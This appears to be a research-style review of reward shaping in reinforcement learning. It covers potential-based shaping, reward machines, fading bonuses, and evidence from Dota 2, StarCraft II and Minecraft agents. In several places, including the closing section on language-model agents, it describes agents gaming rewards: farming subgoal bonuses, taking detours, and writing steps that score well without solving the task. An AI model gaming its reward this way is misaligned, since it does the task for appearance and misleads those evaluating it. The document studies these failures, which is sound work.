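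Longer training with continued exploration also helps separate the causes. In the four-door maze, agents with a terminal reward of 10 and agents with a terminal reward of 1,000 took paths of similar length after 150 episodes, averaging 24.7 and 22.5 steps. By 3,150 episodes, the agents with the smaller reward had all settled on 24 steps, while those with the larger reward had come down to about 12.

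Removing the bonuses and continuing to train is less informative, because an agent that has stopped exploring may keep taking the detour even if it was originally optimal only because of the bonuses.

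## Which repairs work, and against which failure?

Subgoal bonuses cause farming and detours because the agent gets to keep them. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced, encourages the agent in a similar way but later takes the encouragement back. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to completing the task. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

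γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

### Why the extra rewards cancel

If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

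A lap of L steps begins and ends in the same state s, so it adds

γ^L·Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^L)·Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The agent loses 1 when it drops the key. Picking it up again on the next step gives 0.9, discounted to 0.81. Dropping the key and picking it up again therefore adds −0.19 in total, whereas a plain bonus would have given the agent b for every pickup.

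If the potential of s is negative, a lap adds a positive amount, but the agent still can't gain by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the extra rewards around a loop need not be zero, because their total over the whole run is the same for every policy. If the run never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains as long as the potentials are bounded. If the run ends in a terminal state with potential zero, −Φ(s₀) again remains. For every policy, then, the expected return from s changes by the same amount:

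V_shaped(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from every policy's return can't change which policies are best or nearly best. This also holds when moves have random outcomes, because the terms cancel on every possible run.

For the six-step route and the nine-step detour, let the potential be 0 at the start, 2 after the first subgoal, 4 after the second and 0 at the exit, with γ = 0.9. The agent gains 1.8 on reaching the first subgoal and 1.6 on reaching the second. It loses 0.2 on each step between them, 0.4 on each step after the second, and 4 on the last step. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero, so the detour is still worth 4.30 and the direct route 5.90, however large the designer makes the potentials.

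Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal in some task unless the designer assumes more about the task. One such assumption is that the subgoals are one-way and every route passes them in the same order, which is why plain bonuses are safe in those tasks.

### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

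If an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) stays in the return. Potential-based shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next step (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), but the last state has no next step.

Suppose the exit is ten steps away, gives a reward of 10 and has potential zero. A pit three steps away also ends the episode, and the designer has given it a potential of 6 because it is next to the door. With γ = 0.9, reaching the exit is worth 3.87 and falling into the pit is worth 0.9³ × 6 = 4.37, so the best policy is to fall into the pit. Giving both endings the same nonzero potential would also be unsafe, because with discounting a positive final potential is worth more the sooner the episode ends.

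A step limit causes the same problem without any pit. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that when training stops each episode after H steps, the leftover term γ^H·Φ(s_H) depends on where the agent ends up, and therefore on its policy. An agent could do well by waiting beside the exit until time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit fixes this, but the agent then loses Φ all at once on a step it can't predict, unless its state includes the time remaining.

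Some designers deliberately leave a nonzero potential at the end of an episode. If the potential is zero at every ending and the task rewards only the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. An agent that gets the key and opens the door before time runs out then scores the same as one that stands still. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps nonzero final potentials to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

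### Potentials made from subgoals

The ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy. With that potential, the shaped value of every state is zero and learning becomes easy, but a designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues suggest using a rough estimate instead. In their first experiment, an agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They set each square's potential to the negative of its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 16 steps away gets −20.

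In their second experiment, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, the potential is

Φ = −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway to its next flag. With t = 50, the potential starts at −45, rises by 10 with each flag to −5, and reaches 0 at the goal. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can greatly reduce learning time. Plain bonuses would also have been safe here, because every successful route passes the same flags in the same order and the agent can collect each only once. The experiment therefore tests how much subgoal potentials speed up learning, not whether they prevent detours.

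Wang, Poloczek and Jiang (2019), in *Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design*, used a separate potential for each subgoal. A counter i records how many subgoals the agent has reached, and the extra reward comes from the potential for the next one. After the last subgoal, the extra rewards stop. Each potential has the right form on its own, but the terms don't cancel when the counter changes. If the last subgoal has a potential of 5 and the agent reaches it after T steps, the agent keeps γ^T × 5, just as it would keep a one-time bonus. To make the terms cancel, the designer would need a single potential Φ(s, i) and a reward of γΦ(s′, i′) − Φ(s, i), including on the steps where i changes. Wang and colleagues instead limited the harm by choosing among subgoal designs based on how much task reward the trained agents collected, excluding the subgoal rewards.

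*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the potential depend on the whole history of states the agent has visited. The terms still cancel because each history's potential is added once and subtracted once. Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee then applies to policies that can use the same history, but not necessarily to those that see only the current state.

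### Shaping from an expert's map

Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, derive the potential from an expert's simplified model of the task. In their version of DoorKey, the agent moves continuously rather than from square to square and needs hundreds of steps to reach the goal. One expert model divides the floor into grid cells. A cruder one records only which room the agent is in and which objects it is near. A planner finds the lowest-cost path to the goal in the model, and the potential is the negative of that path's cost.

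The planner also gives the agent the next state on the path as a subgoal, but only as an extra input. The agent can ignore it and take any action, unlike an agent inside a fixed hierarchy. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that if the learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy, that policy is also optimal for the original task, even when the expert's model is very inaccurate. The proof relies on the shaping terms canceling. Their published algorithm ends episodes on success, failure or time-out, but it has no step that sets the potential to zero at a time-out, so the proof may not cover the training as they ran it.

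In their experiments, with results averaged over five training runs per task, the method with the grid model consistently had the highest success rate for a given amount of training. The room model was also enough to solve DoorKey. In a U-shaped maze and a room full of lava, however, the room model contained only one room, so it gave almost no guidance and the agents did poorly. Agents trained with shaping alone, without the subgoal as an input, matched the full method in the U-shaped maze and came close in DoorKey, but struggled in tasks whose layout changed more from episode to episode.

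The expert can also define a subgoal badly. Doors in this environment are thinner than a grid cell, so in a naive model one cell could include both sides of a locked door. The planner would then set subgoals that were impossible to reach. Jewett and Saisubramanian fixed this by assigning the area on each side of the door to the neighboring cell.

### What shaping does not protect

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but the agent may still fail to find that policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasizes that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct. A potential that is highest in a dead end therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, but it sends the agent into the dead end first.

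For an agent that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial values. Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Wiewiora that Q-learning with shaping and initial values of zero makes the same updates as unshaped Q-learning with initial values of Φ(s), apart from a constant offset in each state. If both agents choose actions by comparing values within a state, they behave identically. So for a table, Sutton and Barto's advice to put the designer's knowledge into the initial value estimates is another way of doing potential-based shaping. Enough experience corrects a bad initial guess, but training may end before that happens.

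The equivalence doesn't carry over in general to deep reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every nonterminal potential should only shift all returns by the same amount, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which it noticeably changed how well deep agents learned. When a learner reuses stored experience, the shaping terms also stop cancelling if the designer updates the potential but recalculates only the Φ(s′) part of a stored reward.

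Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several repairs in Montezuma's Revenge, applying them to a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states rather than to subgoal rewards. None of the earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy did better than the unmodified curiosity bonus. One of those methods gives the agent bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 from a thousand steps earlier requires a deduction of about 23,000. Any network would find it hard to learn from a deduction that large, which may be one reason the method fails in long episodes.

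ADOPS adjusts the bonus only when it would make the agent prefer an action that is worse for the task, or reject one that is best. It did better than the plain curiosity bonus in the game used to test it. But it judges actions by the agent's own value estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs the bonus.

### One-time rewards need a record

Rewarding each subgoal only once is the simplest repair for farming, but the agent must be able to tell which subgoals it has already collected. Suppose the agent reaches a junction with a subgoal in a dead end on the left and the exit on the right. The best plan may be to go left, collect the reward b, come back and go right. If the state contains only the agent's position, a policy with one fixed action per state can't do this. It either always goes left and never leaves, or always goes right and misses the subgoal.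 Learning is also harder, because the same move into the dead end sometimes gives b and sometimes gives nothing, and the agent can only learn the average.

Adding a yes-or-no flag to the state solves the problem, because the agent can then go left when the flag is off and right when it is on. But if the agent can collect the subgoals in any order, each subgoal doubles the number of possible records, so ten subgoals have 1,024 possible records. If the order is fixed, a counter with 11 values is enough.

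*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general way to write down such records. A reward machine has a small set of states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward rule for each state. In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent gets the coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with no reward. The agent sees both its position and the machine's state, so it can see everything the reward depends on.

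A designer can give a one-time bonus by attaching it to the move from u₀ to u₁ and providing no way back to u₀. A machine can also leave the order of subgoals open. Toro Icarte and colleagues took a set of crafting tasks that others had defined as fixed sequences and removed the unnecessary orderings, so an agent building a bridge could get the iron or the wood first.

### Which reward-machine algorithms keep the optimum

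Ordinary Q-learning over pairs of position and machine state converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. Toro Icarte and colleagues' CRM also does, but learns faster. After every real step, CRM calculates the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced from each of the other machine states, and it learns from all of them. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee can therefore still learn the way there for when it has some.

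HRM, their other method, trains one option for each move between machine states and a higher-level policy to choose among them. An option gets a bonus for causing its move as soon as possible, regardless of what follows. In the coffee task, the option goes to the nearest coffee station even when another station would make the whole trip shorter, just as Dietterich's robot takes the nearest exit from its room.

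The drawback was clear when a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the robot trained with CRM averaged about nine laps, compared with about six for the one trained with HRM. The CRM robot learned to slow down before each point to turn quickly, while the HRM robot ran at full speed and overshot.

HRM sometimes did better than CRM, even though CRM keeps the optimum available. When the robot had to pass four points and reach a fifth, with a reward of 1,000 only at the end, HRM reached the last point in fewer than 90 steps. CRM got there in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) also found that CRM had more trouble than hierarchical methods as rewards became sparser, because it relies on a single reward at the end and doesn't divide the task into parts it can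 solve separately.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also calculate potentials automatically, by solving the machine as a small planning problem and giving each machine state the negative of its value. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, u₀ gets −0.9 and u₁ gets −1. Success is still the best outcome under this shaping, even though stepping on a decoration in u₀ gives the agent 0.9. Wandering forever without getting coffee gives 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting, while a successful delivery gives 0.9 plus the discounted task reward. The shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the two grid worlds, but in a task with continuously moving balls it made every method worse when agents had to learn several tasks at once.

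For all these algorithms, "optimal" means optimal under the rewards the machine gives. If the machine gives large bonuses along a detour, CRM will learn the detour. If it gives the terminal reward only after the key and the door, the agent gets nothing for climbing through the window. To reward that route, the designer has to add a rule that gives the terminal reward for reaching the exit whatever state the machine is in.

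### Fading the bonuses out

A designer can also start with subgoal bonuses and gradually remove them. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced one such method, PIES. It multiplies the agent's expected return from the bonuses by a weight that starts at 1 and drops by 1/C after each episode, so the bonuses no longer count after C episodes. From then on, the optimal policy is the same as in the original task.

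In the detour example with γ = 0.9, the detour is optimal when the bonus b is above 1.14. If b starts at 2 and falls linearly to zero over 1,000 episodes, the direct route becomes optimal after about 430 episodes. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.15, so the detour stays optimal for about 930 episodes. By then, many agents explore so little that they are unlikely to find the direct route, and removing the bonus doesn't improve their odds.

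*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) states formally that once its bonus has decayed to zero, a fixed policy's return is the true return, but that this doesn't undo the updates made with the bonus or turn the agent into one that trained without it. By the paper's bound, a bonus that never decays but is at most 0.01 per step can change a policy's return by up to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99. In the paper's comparison, an agent with a constant bonus did about as well as one with a decaying bonus, but the comparison used only one random seed.

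Fading can also take away guidance that the agent still needs. In Forbes and colleagues' tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the PIES agent's performance fell as its bonus approached zero and never recovered. The agent seems to have needed the bonus to keep reaching the game's rare rewards; it wasn't stuck in a habit that the bonus had taught it. Ye and colleagues' agents, by contrast, improved greatly in two of three games after losing their rules and options, perhaps because by then the game's own score gave them enough to learn from. None of these experiments fades the bonus after agents have settled on a subgoal detour, so it is still unclear how often such habits survive.

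A designer can use measured performance to decide when to remove a bonus. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) keeps one auxiliary reward active at a time, regularly tests the language model on separate problems, and uses only the test score to decide whether the reward stays. The designer doesn't have to guess C in advance, but the optimum may change while a reward is active. None of the 21 adaptive shaping methods Bahrpeyma counts both chooses its extra reward by measured performance and preserves the optimum exactly.

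Designers sometimes combine fading with potential-based shaping, and then the details matter. If the weight w_k changes from step to step, multiplying the whole extra reward by it, as in w_k·[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], breaks the guarantee. An agent could gain 0.9 for picking up the key at full weight and never pay it back because the weight has since dropped to zero. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form as

γ·w_{k+1}·Φ(s′) − w_k·Φ(s)

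With this form, the agent loses the 0.9 on the step when the weight drops, plus an extra amount that offsets discounting over the delay. If the weight changes only between episodes, both forms are safe, because each episode has a fixed potential of w·Φ.

### What shaping cannot do for a hierarchy

Shaping changes the returns of the policies an agent can carry out, but doesn't add new policies. In the key-and-door task with a window, an agent whose subtasks don't include climbing still can't climb, whatever potential the designer gives the squares beyond the window.

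Shaping inside a subtask doesn't correct the choice of exit either. In Dietterich's two-room maze, the optimal policy for the left-room subtask takes the nearest exit, and shaping with a potential of zero at both exits preserves that preference. Potentials of −2 at the upper exit and −6 at the lower one would change it, because without discounting they add −2 or −6 to the subtask's return, the same values as the pseudo-rewards that repair the maze. A nonzero potential at the end, which is a mistake when shaping a whole task, can therefore be useful in a subtask, where the designer wants to change the optimum. The designer still has to find the right values by guessing, by using a method such as Dean and Lin's, or by letting the subtask use the agent's current estimates, as reward-respecting subtasks do.

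The next table shows how each repair affects the four problems. "No effect" means that the repair doesn't address the cause.

| Repair | Farming | Unfinished tasks | Detours | Excluded policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping, with potential zero at every ending | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive to stop short | Removes the incentive, but the agent may still find the detour first | No effect |
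| One-time rewards, with a record in the state | Removes the incentive | No effect when subgoals use up the time | No effect | No effect |
| Smaller bonuses or a larger terminal reward | Works below a threshold that shrinks as γ approaches 1 | Works if B > (n − m)·b and the agent can finish reliably | Works below a threshold if γ is less than 1 | No effect |
| Fading the bonuses out | Removes the incentive eventually, but the habit may remain | Same, and the agent may lose guidance it still needs | Same as for farming | No effect |
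| Stricter subgoal tests, or training each skill from the states the previous one leaves | No effect | Repairs false successes and bad hand-overs | No effect | No effect |
| Reward machine with CRM | Works if the machine pays each subgoal once | No effect when subgoals use up the time | No effect if the machine pays for the detour | Allows every action, but the machine must also reward the shortcut |
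| Single actions available alongside options | No effect | No effect | No effect | Makes every policy available again |
| Corrected exit values or reward-respecting subtasks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Improves the choice among allowed policies but can't restore forbidden ones |

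## How do subgoals chosen by people compare with no subgoals at all?

Repairing subgoal rewards is worthwhile only if agents do better with the repaired rewards than with no subgoals at all. Few researchers have compared the two directly. Most of these comparisons predate 2025 and tested older algorithms, so their results may not apply to current ones.

### Equal and rising rewards on a 60-state chain

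Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, put an agent at the left end of a row of 60 states, with the goal at the right end. At each step the agent moves left or right, and the discount factor is 0.95. Their goal-only reward gives 1 at the goal and −1 in every other state. A second reward adds 19 equal subgoals, one every three states, which give −0.7 instead of −1. A third gives larger rewards for subgoals closer to the goal.

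The best policy under all three rewards is to walk straight to the goal. Q-learning agents learned this policy more slowly with equal subgoals than with the goal-only reward. They learned it significantly faster with rising subgoals than with equal ones.

Equal subgoals slow learning here because they nearly cause farming. An agent that steps back and forth over a subgoal gets −0.7 and −1 alternately, an average of −0.85 per step. Walking forward averages −0.9 per step because only every third state is a subgoal. Walking forward is still better because reaching the goal ends the penalties, but the goal is 57 steps from the first subgoal, so discounting removes most of that benefit. From the first subgoal, walking to the goal is worth −17.03 and going back and forth forever is worth −17.08. With the goal-only reward, the same two choices are worth −18.81 and −20. That difference is about 27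 times as large, so an agent working from rough estimates can tell the choices apart much sooner. Raising the subgoal reward above about −0.69 would make going back and forth the best policy.

When each subgoal is worth more than the last, the agent has a reason to move on that doesn't depend on the distant goal. Sowerby and colleagues measure this with the "subjective discount", the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still clearly the best, meaning that the right action is better by at least 0.01. It is 0.9238 for the goal-only reward and 0.8232 for rising subgoals. At 0.8232, an agent at the first subgoal discounts the goal's reward to about one fifty-thousandth of its value and still goes the right way. For equal subgoals, the subjective discount is 0.9510, slightly above the agent's own discount factor of 0.95. At 0.95, the right action is still better with equal subgoals,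 but only by about 0.004, which is less than the required 0.01.

The goal-only reward in this comparison includes a penalty for every step, so it isn't sparse. If all estimates start at zero, the penalty makes actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which leads it to explore. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere doesn't have this effect, and agents learned more slowly with it. The experiment therefore shows that a step penalty can work better than badly sized subgoals, but not that agents can do without any guidance.

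The chain experiment also can't show that subgoals exclude a better strategy, since the chain has only one route. Sowerby and colleagues scored agents by how often their preferred action matched a policy chosen in advance, so an unexpected improvement would have counted as an error. They calculated the rising rewards with a linear program that needed that policy and a map of the task.

### Subgoals supplied by participants

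*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* took its subgoals from people who were not designing the agent. Ten participants, half of them graduate students in computer science, each marked two subgoals on a map for two navigation tasks, walking through four connected rooms and pushing a ball around obstacles. Five other people, all amateurs in computer science, wrote down how they would teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it, as if teaching their own child. All five gave the same two subgoals, reaching the box and grasping it.

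The researchers compared agents that used these subgoals with agents that used random subgoals or none. The table shows how much training, on average, each group needed to reach a set level of performance.

| Task and level | Participants' subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, goal within 50 steps | 35.9 episodes | 37.7 episodes | 53.9 episodes |
| Ball, goal within 1,000 steps | 63.7 episodes | 72.4 episodes | 101 episodes |
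| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 epochs | 175 epochs | 110 epochs |

In both navigation tasks, random subgoals worked about as well as the participants' choices. According to the paper, about 65% of random states in the four rooms and about 20% in the ball task lay on a best route, so random subgoals often led in the right direction by chance. In the robot task, no random states lay on a best route, and random subgoals were significantly worse than the participants' and slower on average than no subgoals.

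Subgoals chosen by people had a statistically significant advantage over no subgoals only in the ball task. In the four-rooms task, the test may have missed a real difference because it included a fourth method, which gave a high potential only to the subgoal states and took 376 episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 444. Variation that large can keep a test from detecting a gap of 18 episodes between two methods with standard deviations of 11.7 and 17.8. In the robot task, training times varied too much, over too few runs, for the difference between 75 and 110 epochs to be significant.

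The researchers also tuned the size of the potential for each task and found that a wrong value could make learning worse. The best value in both navigation tasks was a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal.

All the subgoal rewards in this study were potential-based, so they couldn't change which policy was best. The study therefore measures how much human subgoals speed up learning when the rewards create no incentive for detours. In each task, final performance did not differ significantly among the methods that used participants' subgoals, random subgoals and no subgoals.

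### Subgoals chosen by a user after training

Lee (2022), in *Learning User-Defined Sub-Goals Using Memory Editing in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to let a user direct an agent through chosen points on its way to a goal. During training, the method picked subgoals from the states the agent had passed through in the top 1% of its last 1,000 episodes, and rewarded the agent for learning to reach them. The user chose subgoals only when testing the trained agent.

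Lee compared agents trained with and without subgoals in a four-stage maze, where the agent had to collect a key before it could leave each stage. The agent received a reward of 10 for the key, 20 for the door and −10 for a penalty square. Agents trained with subgoals cleared all four stages in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 for the same algorithm without them, although the agents without subgoals were ahead early in training. With so few runs, a difference in clearance rates at least this large would appear about 14% of the time even if the subgoals had no effect.

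When Lee then gave the agent two extra points to visit in each stage, it no longer took nearly the shortest path. It sometimes ignored the points or walked over the penalty square. Some extra distance is unavoidable when a user asks for a detour, but walking over the penalty square is harder to justify. Lee suggests that the agent was confused about whether to go to the subgoal, the key or the door.

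The paper describes the agent that took nearly the shortest path inconsistently, in one place as having no subgoals to follow in the test and in another as never having learned any. If it only had none to follow in the test, subgoal training did no lasting harm and the path got longer only because of the user's instructions. But if it never learned any, the training itself could have made the path longer.

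### OpenAI Five

Large game-playing systems are the best evidence that hand-chosen rewards can work. OpenAI Five learned the team battle game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. Its designers set the rewards once, at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) call these rewards important for successful training. They modeled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantees don't apply.

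Besides the small size of the repeatable rewards, two rules kept farming in check. The first subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's own. Most training games pitted the agent against a copy of itself, so without this rule both sides could have collected reward by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. With it, the rewards cancel out if both teams gather equally. The second rule multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes, gold earns about a tenth of its starting reward, while the reward for winning doesn't change. Even if a game never ended and the agent didn't discount future rewards, a steady income would add up to only about 20 minutes' worth at the starting rate. Berner and colleagues introduced this rule for another reason, to stop the larger rewards late in a game from dominating what the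 agent learned.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports a small-scale experiment in which an agent was rewarded only for winning and losing. It reached a skill rating of 155, where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. A difference of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. The agent learned to coordinate fights late in the game but seemed weaker at the beginning, and it needed far more training than an agent with the full set of rewards. The two agents also differed in their discount factors, because the win-only agent had to look an hour ahead instead of three minutes.

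OpenAI (2018) reports an earlier trial in the one-against-one version of the game. The agent rewarded only for winning trained about ten times more slowly than the best agent with extra rewards, and reached a rating of 70 compared with 90. The win-only agent still played at a semi-professional level. The same post describes creep blocking, in which a hero slows down its own side's soldiers by standing in their way. The designers had taught this skill with a special reward, but a later agent learned it without one after someone left the training running during a vacation, so that reward saved time but wasn't necessary.

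The extra rewards may have kept OpenAI Five from a better strategy. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fought whoever came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local optimum that brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources in the other lanes. They then assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from a hero's reward for each second it spent in the wrong one. Before the other adjustments, the penalty for 34 seconds in the wrong lane was larger than the reward for winning. When they later trained agents with and without this rule, it made little difference.

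An accident also gave direct evidence that the total reward could fail to reflect a real improvement. While fixing a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its total reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the change. Because the total includes a reward for winning, either the other rewards fell as wins increased, or the gain in the total was too small to notice. The improvement was small, though, and the altered network didn't obviously play a different strategy.

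A second training run, with the final version of the game and the reward, produced an agent that beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Rewards of the same kind therefore allowed much stronger play, so OpenAI Five's remaining weaknesses don't show that its rewards had ruled out any strategy. Its actions were more clearly restricted, because a script bought the heroes' items in an order that was fixed apart from some variation during training, and the agent could not learn a new one. Berner and colleagues think it could eventually have played better by choosing items itself. The agent did depart from human habits in other ways. It moved heroes between areas of the map much more often than people do, and gave early gold to supporting heroes, who usually go without it.

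### AlphaStar and StarCraft II

The strategy game StarCraft II was much harder for agents rewarded only at the end. In *StarCraft II* (2017), agents rewarded for the outcome alone developed no workable strategy for the full game, and agents rewarded with the game's own score also won no games. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) used a hierarchical agent and found that a win-or-loss reward worked as well as a handcrafted one against easy opponents but worse against a harder one. It also found that an agent trying to raise the game's score could miss its best chance to attack the enemy base. A reward for intermediate results could therefore help or hurt in the same game, depending on who designed it and why.

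AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league in StarCraft II, in 2019, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). It relied on human strategies much more openly. It first learned to imitate human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that its policy also took as input a summary of a strategy sampled from human data, such as a build order (the sequence in which a player builds structures and units). AlphaStar received pseudo-rewards for following that order. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) adds that the summary covered the first 20 buildings and units, and that training penalized the agent for straying from the actions human players would take.

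A build order is a list of subgoals, but AlphaStar didn't have to follow the same list in every game. Sampling from many players exposed it to many openings, including some that a single designer would have left out. The first 20 items also cover only the early game, and each comes up once in the sequence, so building the same thing endlessly earns no extra reward. AlphaStar then trained in a league that included opponents meant to find its weaknesses, which would have exposed an opening that always lost to some counter-strategy.

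None of this shows whether a strong opening exists that no human has played. Removing only the build-order reward wouldn't show it either, because the agent would still start from human games and be penalized for moving away from them. That comparison measures how much the reward helps an agent that already plays like a person.

### Milestones in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond first has to make a series of tools, each of which lets the player collect materials for the next. Dreamer V3, first described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published in 2025, learned from rewards for 12 milestones, from a log, a plank and a stick up to an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The agent got a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and got 0.01 for each heart it recovered, so getting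 hurt on purpose and healing gained it almost nothing.

Rewarding each item only once prevents farming, but the agent must work out how many of each item it needs. For example, it needs several logs but gets a reward only for the first. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) rewarded each required item until the agent had enough, which gives more guidance and still stops the agent from collecting logs forever.

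An earlier version of the environment ended the episode when the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond, so many successful attempts earned no reward for the diamond. The Dreamer researchers had to correct this.

Most of Minecraft's milestones are real requirements, like the key for a locked door, so rewarding them excludes few strategies. But the way an agent reaches one milestone can still slow its later progress. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, calls its own reward "deceptive" in places. After making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. The agent needs a crafting table to turn the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe, so if it plans for both rewards, it should spend a few seconds picking up the table to save time later. An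 agent that has so far learned only about the cobblestone reward will leave the table behind.

A newer agent, Mirror, comes closer to a comparison without milestone rewards, because it received no reward for any item. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 2,946 hours of Minecraft recordings to predict what a skilled player would see next. A second model, which started untrained, predicted the actions that would lead there, tried them in the game and learned from what happened. According to Ryu and colleagues, Mirror was the first agent to obtain an iron pickaxe with neither rewards nor recorded expert actions.

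Agents evidently don't need milestone rewards to get as far as an iron pickaxe. Mirror's success without them doesn't show that they hold agents back, however, because Mirror learned from recordings of human play. It also tends to follow the route those people took, so human ideas about what to do next still shape its behavior. According to Ryu and colleagues, Dreamer V4, the successor to Dreamer V3, uses rewards and also learns from the recorded actions of experts, so it isn't a cleaner test.

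### Why a lost strategy is hard to prove

Zhai and colleagues knew the shortest route through the MiniGrid maze with four doors, so they could see that bonuses had drawn agents away from it. Nobody knows the best way to play Dota 2 or StarCraft II, so subgoals may exclude better strategies in these games without anyone noticing. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that few strategies are excluded. Only an agent trained without the subgoals can find such a strategy.

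Training such an agent is informative mainly if it wins. If it loses, as the win-only Dota agents did, there may be no better strategy, or the agent may not have trained long enough to find one. Longer training could require far more computing. OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the tenfold slowdown from the one-against-one trial applied to the full game, a win-only agent would need about 7,700 petaflop/s-days to get as far. Berner and colleagues leave the trade-offs of sparse rewards to future work.

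A test that needs less compute would start with the trained agent and make two copies. One copy would continue training with the full set of rewards, and the other with only the reward for winning. The first copy is necessary because more training can improve an agent whatever its rewards. If the second copy consistently beat the first, the extra rewards had been holding the agent back. If it didn't, the result would be less clear, because the agent may have stopped exploring.

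## Do language-model agents trained on milestone rewards fail in the same ways?

Language-model agents clearly show two of the three failures. They make tool calls that don't help with the task, and they produce steps that score well without solving the problem. It is harder to tell whether milestones also keep them from using better methods.

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It becomes an agent when some of that text has effects, such as running a search or clicking a button, and it receives the results as more text. The state is everything the model has read and written so far, and an action is the next stretch of text it writes. The terminal reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right or the task is done.

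### From one final reward to milestones

GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times. It compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. In its basic form, it gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless click in a successful attempt also becomes more likely.

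If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO learns nothing from the final reward. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts per task fails all eight about two thirds of the time. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, which take three main forms:

- A milestone reward is for reaching a recognizable stage, such as opening the right page.
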